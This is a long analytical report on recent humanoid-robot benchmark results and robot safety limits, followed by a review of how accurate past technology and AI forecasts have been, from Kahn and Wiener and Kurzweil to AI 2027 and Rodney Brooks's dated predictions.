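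Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, but its results varied sharply by task. All nine models got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, and Astra also got full marks on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If full marks means ten successes out of ten, Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at those four tasks but in only 21 of 60 at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models together racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher attempts. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

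Some of this weakness comes from the way developers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which Astra tried to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With better control software and the same model, its successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to about $13. Four minutes is still very slow for three bottles, but such a large gain without a new model suggests that current tests understate what these models could do.

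Progress has been fast since the summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and measures the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and to 43% by November. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every specialised robot model.

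Playground also reports that "relative capabilities" rose more than ninefold in those three months. This measure is the odds that the top system beats π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence. The odds reached about 104 to 1 in November, which implies roughly 11 to 1 in August. The increase is smaller than it sounds, because the top system's chance of winning a comparison with π0 rose only from about 92% to 99%. The count of completed tasks is easier to interpret and also shows a clear acceleration.

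Scores also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Understanding Robots examined 42 simulated tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, briefly ranked first. It did so by excelling at tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, so a couple more precision tasks might have put another model on top. Precision has improved since then. Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August, followed by a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months.

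### Reliability, heat and falls

The best result from a working factory comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents as Google's most capable model of its kind. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, humanoids running the model took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae reports a success rate of 96%. This is much higher than the rates for household tasks, partly because the developers could train for one job in one setting. But a robot that tried the job 500 times in a shift would still fail about 20 times, which is a lot for a production line, and someone would have to notice and correct each failure.

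Overheating can also limit how long robots work. Understanding AI reports that a year or two ago, the Unitree G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it overheated and needed 30 to 60 minutes of rest. The company has since improved the design, and operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. The G1 is a cheap robot, so more expensive ones may run longer. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* notes that the winning robot had a powerful liquid-cooling system.

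Heat is a safety problem for legged robots because most humanoids must run their motors constantly to stay upright, and they fall if the motors stop. Small faults can also make them fall. In some Agility Robotics robots, a circuit board in the leg gradually bent over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable and the robot collapsed.

Size makes falls much more dangerous. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. It also falls from twice the height, so a simple collapse releases about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers. 1X, which plans to put light, soft-bodied humanoids into homes, has excluded families with young children from its testing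 programme. Wheeled robots avoid most of the problem but can't climb stairs.

### Forecasts for robots

Playground's forecast is the most optimistic. If progress continues at its pace since September, within a year the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, in minutes and for about $12 each. The forecast extends only three months of progress, much of it from two new language models, so it could easily be wrong. Even if it comes true, robots at that speed and price would be too slow and expensive for most household work.

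The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were more cautious, giving a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which robots can help in any home or factory by the end of 2030. Understanding AI predicts that overcoming the remaining obstacles will take many years, and perhaps decades.

Brooks makes the most pessimistic forecast in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and walking humanoids to stay too dangerous for people to be near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. The prediction about hands looks less likely to hold after a year in which robots peeled oranges and learned tasks from one example, though neither result comes close to showing that robots can do a full day's work in a factory. The prediction about walking is more likely to hold, because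 better AI doesn't reduce the weight of a robot that falls when its battery fails. But Agility is already working on that problem. In a comment under Brooks's 2025 essay, someone writing on the company's behalf called 24 months a conservative estimate for a humanoid that can safely leave its enclosure in a factory, which would mean about September 2027.

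## How well past technology predictions did

People have published predictions about technology for more than a century. Unlike a forecast about robot hands in 2036, many of these can now be checked because their dates have passed. Several researchers have counted how many came true. Their results range from 3% for a well-known physicist to 86% for an inventor who scored his own predictions, and much of that range comes from differences in scoring.

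### What a fair score needs

To score a prediction, a judge needs a claim clear enough to be proved wrong and a date by which it should have come true. The judge should also consider how confident the forecaster was. If six of ten predicted events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 60% chance was well calibrated, while one who gave each 95% was badly overconfident. The judge should score everything the forecaster predicted, or a sample chosen without knowing the results, and should have no stake in the outcome.

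Old predictions are often too vague to score. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) counted this as wrong. A reader objected in the comments that the first satellite flew only eight years after the prediction. The person who had collected the data replied that Heinlein was describing old people retiring to the Moon, so he must have meant mass travel, which hasn't happened. Both had their facts right but interpreted "space travel" differently. A more specific prediction, such as that a thousand people would live on the Moon by 1999, would have avoided the dispute.

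The same two people disagreed in the other direction about Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The data listed it as right, apparently because of autopilots, but the reader called it a complete miss, and the data collector settled on "ambiguous". Critics can disagree just as widely about a whole list of predictions. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, found Heinlein's bold and accurate on the whole, while the critic Justin Rye found them laughably inaccurate.

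A hit rate also means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people who expected something dramatic. Some predictions fail because people believed them. *What we got wrong*, by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), cites the warning that computers would crash on 1 January 2000. Technicians fixed the fault in time, so the warning was useful but would count as a miss under strict scoring.

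### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

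About 45% of the forecasts passed. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The bar was fairly high. A forecast that got a 2 from six experts and a 3 ("not yet") from the other two averaged 2.25 and failed.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, transport and health. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. If so, forecasts of cognitive capability may deserve more trust than forecasts of robots, which also depend on motors, batteries and hands.

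Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the main list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers their probable meaning from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would have bet on those at odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. This suggests that they gave each innovation on the main list a chance above 83%.

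If Kahn and Wiener gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 happened, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The list still has some value, because many of the innovations on it did happen. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations, so it is hard to know how obvious the correct predictions were. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations any other way.

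### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to score predictions by people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein, sometimes called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and commissioned Arb Research to do the scoring. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and left out their stories. It marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and offered readers money for corrections.

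The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones and near misses. The last column is the total minus the purely technical predictions.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
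| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |
| Together | 44% (171 of 389) | 51% (110 of 216) | 35% (61 of 173) |

Asimov's correct predictions are the most impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

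The difficulty ratings may be unreliable, however. Arb had to judge decades later how surprising each prediction was when the author made it. Clarke scored 58% on the difficult predictions and 47% overall, which would be odd if the ratings were accurate. The choice of writers may also be somewhat biased. One reader suggested that science fiction writers whose visions of the future soon looked ridiculous would have been less likely to end up in a "Big Three".

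In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested how repeatable the scoring is by giving one of Asimov's articles to a language model with roughly the same instructions. Of ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven got the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together, so even this modest agreement overstates how repeatable the scoring is. An older model was inconsistent in what it counted as a prediction, finding between six and 17 in the same article.

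### Five scores for Ray Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is known for arguing that technology improves exponentially, and unlike most futurists he attached dates to his claims.

| Scorer | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | the same 172 | 30% |
| A later group of Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
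| Dan Luu | 59, for various years | 7% |

The second and third scores come from *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 in one of Kurzweil's books into separate statements, and volunteers rated each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. The table counts "true" and "weakly true" as right. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52% of the verdicts were plainly "false". The last score is from Dan Luu, a software engineer. Spicer cites his analysis as a challenge to this kind of work.

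Kurzweil had the most to gain from a high score, and his count includes a dozen predictions that were off by a year or two. But the independent scores also differ widely, partly for mundane reasons. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the intelligent roads didn't exist.

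Luu objects that the 2019 figures are shares of all the verdicts, not of the predictions. If each prediction had convinced 24% of the judges, the total would be 24% even though most judges rejected each one. By Luu's count, only three of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounds to "true".

He is right about the arithmetic, but his replacement is very harsh. If 29 of 34 judges call a prediction true and five call it false, its average is about 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". Only 32 of the 105 predictions had an average close to "false", so about two-thirds fell in between. Because of that middle group, a lenient judge and a strict one can report very different numbers for the same list.

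Kurzweil's record also shows that trends in computing power are a poor guide to which products will follow. Computers did get much faster, but the judges all agreed that phone calls in 2019 didn't include three-dimensional images realistic enough to fool people about who was in the room. Kurzweil did better on software, such as live captions and translation, than on hardware and biology, according to one reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*.

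### Fine or poor?

Karnofsky concludes that the record of past futurists looks "fine", while Luu concludes that it is poor. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists rather than science fiction writers, and scored their predictions strictly as written. Most had made too few predictions precise enough to score. Of the others, Luu judged 7% of Kurzweil's predictions correct, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of the business writer Patrick Dixon's.

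A good part of the disagreement comes from which people were assessed. Luu accepts that even under stricter rules the three novelists would do significantly better than the futurists on his list. This makes some sense, because a professional futurist can become famous by making hundreds of bold claims and advertising the few that come true.

Leniency towards near misses explains less of the difference between Karnofsky's and Luu's assessments. Karnofsky leaves out the 69 predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses, while Luu would count a near miss as a miss. Counting all 69 as misses would lower the three writers' combined score from 44% to 37%.

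What counts as a prediction probably matters more. Luu refuses to score statements that something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend will become somewhat stronger, and he found several of these among the predictions Arb marked as right. Some of Arb's own notes support him. For example, Arb marked as right Clarke's remark that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, but commented that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". Nobody has rescored the whole list by Luu's rules, so it isn't clear how far the 37% figure would fall.

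Karnofsky and Luu are also answering different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether long-range prediction is hopeless, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history and critics tell him that nobody can see so far ahead. Being right about a third of the time on specific claims decades away is a decent result for that purpose. Luu wants to know whose predictions one could rely on, and a third is too low for that, since someone who planned a career around any single prediction on these lists would more likely than not have been disappointed.

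Karnofsky also argues that today's AI forecasts should do better, because forecasters spend thousands of hours on them, survey experts and practise giving probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is only as good as the understanding behind it, and that an elaborate model can still depend on one guessed number. A reader of Karnofsky's essay suspected that long institutional reports might even do worse than Asimov, because their authors want to look respectable. Nobody can settle this yet, because the forecasts are mostly about future years.

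Luu thinks deep knowledge of a subject is what makes predictions accurate. His best evidence is people like Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years in his own industry, and got about half right. But Luu admits that he picked these people from memory because they had done well. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared many Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped weakly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. Wise's sample is older, but it wasn't selected for success, so it is better evidence of whether expertise helps.

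### Right about the device, wrong about the date

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impressions from reading many old predictions. His impression is that futurists are much better than the educated opinion of their day at judging what will become technically possible, but often expect it too soon. He also thinks they show little ability to predict a technology's social consequences or which working inventions will sell. He says a systematic survey of such predictions would be expensive.

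Most of the evidence on timing suggests that technologies arrive later than predicted. A Scientific American report card on Asimov's 1964 predictions concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 came true a few years late. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of change because he had noticed that technology businesses usually fail because they get the timing wrong, not because they can't build the product. But mobile phones and televisions arrived earlier than people had predicted, according to EUISS.

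The comparison is somewhat unfair to predictions with dates, though. A claim that something is possible can come true at any time and is almost never proved false, while a dated prediction fails if the event hasn't happened by then. Armstrong made the related point that most of Kurzweil's predictions would stay true once they came true, so Kurzweil's score should rise with time even if his timing was poor. Similarly, human hibernation may yet turn out to be possible, in which case Kahn and Wiener would have been wrong only about the timing.

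The three novelists' scores don't help much here, because most of their predictions had no date. Arb usually assumed that an undated prediction looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average. So 51% is roughly the share of technologies that had appeared by the date Arb assumed the writer meant. It combines errors about what was possible with errors about timing, and some of the timing errors may be Arb's.

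### Predicting what people will do

Muehlhauser's third impression, that people predict technologies more accurately than their effects, has the best support. The three novelists were right 51% of the time about what technology could do and 35% of the time about its effects on the economy or culture. All three did worse on effects. If near misses count as misses, the figures fall to 42% and 31%. Wise also found significantly lower accuracy on effects, using different judges and predictions from an earlier period.

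Albright's results add little to this, because almost every field scored 50% or less, not just "lifestyle", and Kahn and Wiener's list was about technical innovations.

Clarke's 1986 predictions about life in 2019 suggest which social changes are hard to predict. Arb judged that he was right about students writing essays on computers and sending them to their professors online, and about part-time authors publishing their own books. It judged that he was wrong about space medicine being the most prestigious training for a doctor, and about people forming societies to recreate the experience of nearly dying. The correct predictions involved people doing something familiar with a better tool, while the incorrect ones required people to admire or want something new. A few examples can't establish a rule, but this difference seems like a sensible reason to trust the first kind of prediction more.

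Even a correct forecast of a technical trend can lead to a wrong forecast of how people will live. In 1998 Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but didn't foresee that they would make the extra lines unnecessary. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. The technology was ready, but people mostly preferred to meet in person until the pandemic in 2020 led them to meet remotely.

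Several of Asimov's predictions failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Scientific American says some of his hopes, including a worldwide campaign for birth control, went unrealized because of a lack of will.

None of these scored lists has a separate category for social norms. Arb's "culture" label covers topics from the length of sports matches to the future of cinema, and Arb dropped predictions unrelated to technology. The 35% is therefore a score for social and economic effects in general, and forecasts of social norms could be better or worse.

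The closest thing to a record of predictions about norms is a set of examples in EUISS's paper, whose author chose them because they were mistakes. According to the paper, no futurist foresaw the large-scale entry of women into paid work. Once the change was under way, people overestimated how far it would go. A 1983 article calculated that at the pace of 1960–1980, married American women aged 25 to 44 would be as likely as married men to be in the labour force within 15 years, at about 97%. The rate levelled off at around 60% in the early 1990s. Futurists who saw divorce rising from the 1960s likewise predicted the end of marriage, but marriage rates have been stable since the 1990s, at about half their former level. In both cases the direction of change was easy to see by then, but forecasters wrongly assumed that it would continue at the same speed until it was complete.

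## How well forecasts about AI and robots have done

Few forecasts about modern AI are old enough to check. In those that are, experts mostly expected AI progress in mathematics and programming to take longer than it did, while car companies expected driverless cars many years too soon. This record partly supports moving forecast dates earlier for mental work and later for physical work, but some forecasts for each kind of work were wrong in the opposite direction.

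### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That August and September, LEAP's organisers asked the panel how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to solve one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public answered similarly. Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked out with Claude, 14 months after the survey closed.

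If the 10% for 2027 is spread evenly over the period, the experts thought there was about a 5% chance of a proof that early. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so one surprise can't show that the forecast was unreasonable. The reasons behind the forecasts are more informative. Panellists with low forecasts argued that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and that the school olympiad problems AI had begun to master can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Several thought that AI would need a new architecture. Those with high forecasts pointed out that a computer can check mathematics, and many cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

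Press reports later identified that problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Hassabis seems to have been off by only a few months, although the first announcement came from a rival. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that OpenAI described its technology as key to a Navier–Stokes breakthrough in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the problem the same day as the Riemann proof.

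The panel's forecast isn't officially settled yet, because the question depends on the Clay institute reporting that someone has found a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The process took seven years for the one earlier solution. Mayland therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

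On Mayland's reading, the earliest possible "yes" is late 2028, and if the wait is seven years again, it would last until late 2033. The 2030 question could then resolve as "no" four years after the proof. Clay also hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

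However, the two-year rule explains little of the panel's error. Anyone who applied it strictly in autumn 2025 would have given almost no chance for 2027, as Mayland did. The median expert gave 10%, so most experts probably had the proof itself in mind. The rule also hardly affects the forecast for 2040, where a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 30% or less.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a harder version of the question, remains open. It requires a peer-reviewed solution by an AI working independently, which would exclude the Riemann proof because Alpöge steered the work. The median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters.

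### Coding problems and long software tasks

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

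Progress expected to take five years had apparently taken a few weeks. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so by that count GPT-5.2 added two. A set this small is a poor measure of how wrong the panel was, but the direction of the error fits the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

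Ajeya Cotra, a careful forecaster, made the same mistake. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. The growth rate since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours because recent growth might have been faster.

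In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of the set's 19 tasks that take people longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the January forecast already felt much too conservative, and raised it to more than 100 hours. By this account, the January forecast had relied too much on the long-run trend rather than the faster recent one.

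Cotra also gave a reason why horizons might suddenly lengthen. A year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, whereas several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging because each step depends on the last. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer ones by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra doubts this will work fully, since splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

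Neither forecast can be scored properly, because METR's tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Benjamin Todd extrapolates to 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, which is above Cotra's first median but far below her second. If he is roughly right, her revised forecast was further off than her original one.

### A year of forecasts that came due together

A fairer test takes many forecasts with the same deadline and scores them all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI. Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

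| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop (OSWorld) | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 41% |
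| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was about right twice, too low twice and too high once, a much better record than LEAP's on coding problems. The biggest miss was on revenue. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also started from a figure that was several months old, though tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion.

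Only the last row is about how the public would respond, and there the forecasters expected change too soon. Some thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a leading political concern within the year.

People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-range forecasts as people who expected it later. This is a reason to doubt that projects such as LEAP can use short-range accuracy to learn whose long-range views to trust. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores lead to machines that can do whole jobs.

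### *AI 2027* against events

The *AI 2027* scenario has been graded by its own writers. For each measurable prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, so 50% means progress was half as fast as predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo first gave a figure of 65% for 2025 and later raised it to 75%. The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives 75% for the February data, but they averaged by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate.

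The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Progress in time horizons was at 104% of the predicted pace by one curve and 66% by another, because the originally published graph contained an error. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now put the lead at two months at most.

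The authors later estimated that AI's speedup of Anthropic's research was five months ahead of the scenario. That is compatible with the 75% figure because it covers only that one quantity. Other parts of the scenario still look too fast. For example, it had the leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

Forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and finds that only Todd moved his date for AGI earlier in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. If forecasters always erred in one direction, they would keep revising in the other, so this change suggests that some of their error comes from overreacting to the latest year's news.

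### Overestimates since the 1950s

For decades, the best-known forecasts about AI and mental work were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is still not true. The tendency to underestimate AI at mental work is therefore recent.

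More recent forecasts have a mixed record. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A year-ahead prediction is usually that something will happen, so many of the misses were presumably overestimates. The publisher grades its own predictions, but it can't quietly drop the misses because the predictions are already published.

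Bolder forecasts take longer to judge. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that openly released models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. The "on track" ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because a prediction can be on track for years and then fail.

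### Self-driving cars

The clearest overestimates about physical work are the promises car companies made a decade ago. In 2015, Chris Urmson said he wanted to spare his son from needing a driving licence. Understanding AI cites two promises from the following year. Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

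In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Mayland assumes that this share will double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. At that rate it would pass 50% in 2032, about 11 years after the date Zimmer predicted for Lyft. The actual date would probably be later, because growth usually slows as a technology becomes common.

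Waymo's cars now crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. It has been harder to overcome legal objections, build and maintain a fleet, and handle the huge number of rare situations on real roads. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation to the company's staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A successful test drive doesn't show whether a problem that is rare for one car could affect a whole fleet in the same hour.

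LEAP's experts may still be too optimistic about self-driving cars. Their median forecast for 2027 was 7.3% of trips, more than three times Mayland's figure. Mayland suspects that they expect the cars to spread as quickly as AI improves, and thinks AI's abilities grow faster than people put them to use. The forecasts for 2030 are close, at 20% from LEAP's experts and 17.3% from Mayland.

Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, two roboticists quoted in Understanding AI, write that research on robots handling objects now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. If they are right, robots could be delayed as self-driving cars were, despite today's impressive demonstrations. But a robot that drops a plate is less dangerous than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, so companies may be able to put imperfect robots to work sooner.

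### Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions

Rodney Brooks did not believe the car companies at the time. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "NET 2028", meaning the event will happen no earlier than 2028. Some are marked "BY", meaning it will happen by the given year, and a few are marked "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050.

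In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven predictions early, in the summer of 2026. Six were that something would happen no earlier than a given date, and he counts all six as correct. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo was on course for about ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027. He also predicted that robots would not physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and he knows of no reliable demonstration of help with even one. The seventh prediction, which Brooks concedes was too optimistic, was that space companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

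A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens too soon. "NET 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. The result can therefore show that a forecaster was too pessimistic, but not too optimistic. Someone who had written "no earlier than next year" beside every item on Brooks's list would have scored almost perfectly while providing no useful information. Brooks's dates are informative mainly because Ford, Lyft and others were promising much earlier ones.

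A prediction that something will not happen before a certain date can be correct even if the date is much too early. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, but he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He also writes that his dates of 2030 and 2035 for robots that can get around any home are "in real danger", because no laboratory has demonstrated one. A delay can't make those predictions wrong, since they only rule out an earlier arrival. The remark makes sense if Brooks also thought of the dates as roughly when the robots would arrive. On that reading, even he expected them too soon.

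A "no earlier than" date can be proved wrong only if the event happens sooner, and whether that has happened to one of Brooks's dates depends on what counts as driverless. He predicted that a driverless taxi service that picks up and drops off passengers wherever they like, even within part of one city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo already appears to offer this. Brooks objects that remote staff can give the cars instructions and that gig workers come out to close doors, whereas companies had promised cars that needed no such help. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". His description of Waymo's service is fair, but he agreed to count services with remote staff for his 50-city prediction. By the same test, the 2032 date was too pessimistic by at least six years.

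In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also lists what he missed. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, which is a better test because it could have come too early or too late. Language models fitted the dates, but he did not foresee that they would be the next big thing. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches in its first eight years to 582 in total by the end of 2025. That is growth of 38% a year in a complicated physical technology, so machines don't always spread slowly. Overall, he judges that he was "a little too optimistic".

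### How to correct a forecast

Forecasts about mental and physical work have erred differently partly because different kinds of forecasters made them. Panels with little to sell made most of the forecasts that proved too slow, while companies describing their own products made those that proved too fast. But some difference remains between similar forecasters. Hassabis was off by months on mathematics, while Zimmer will have been off by about a decade on cars.

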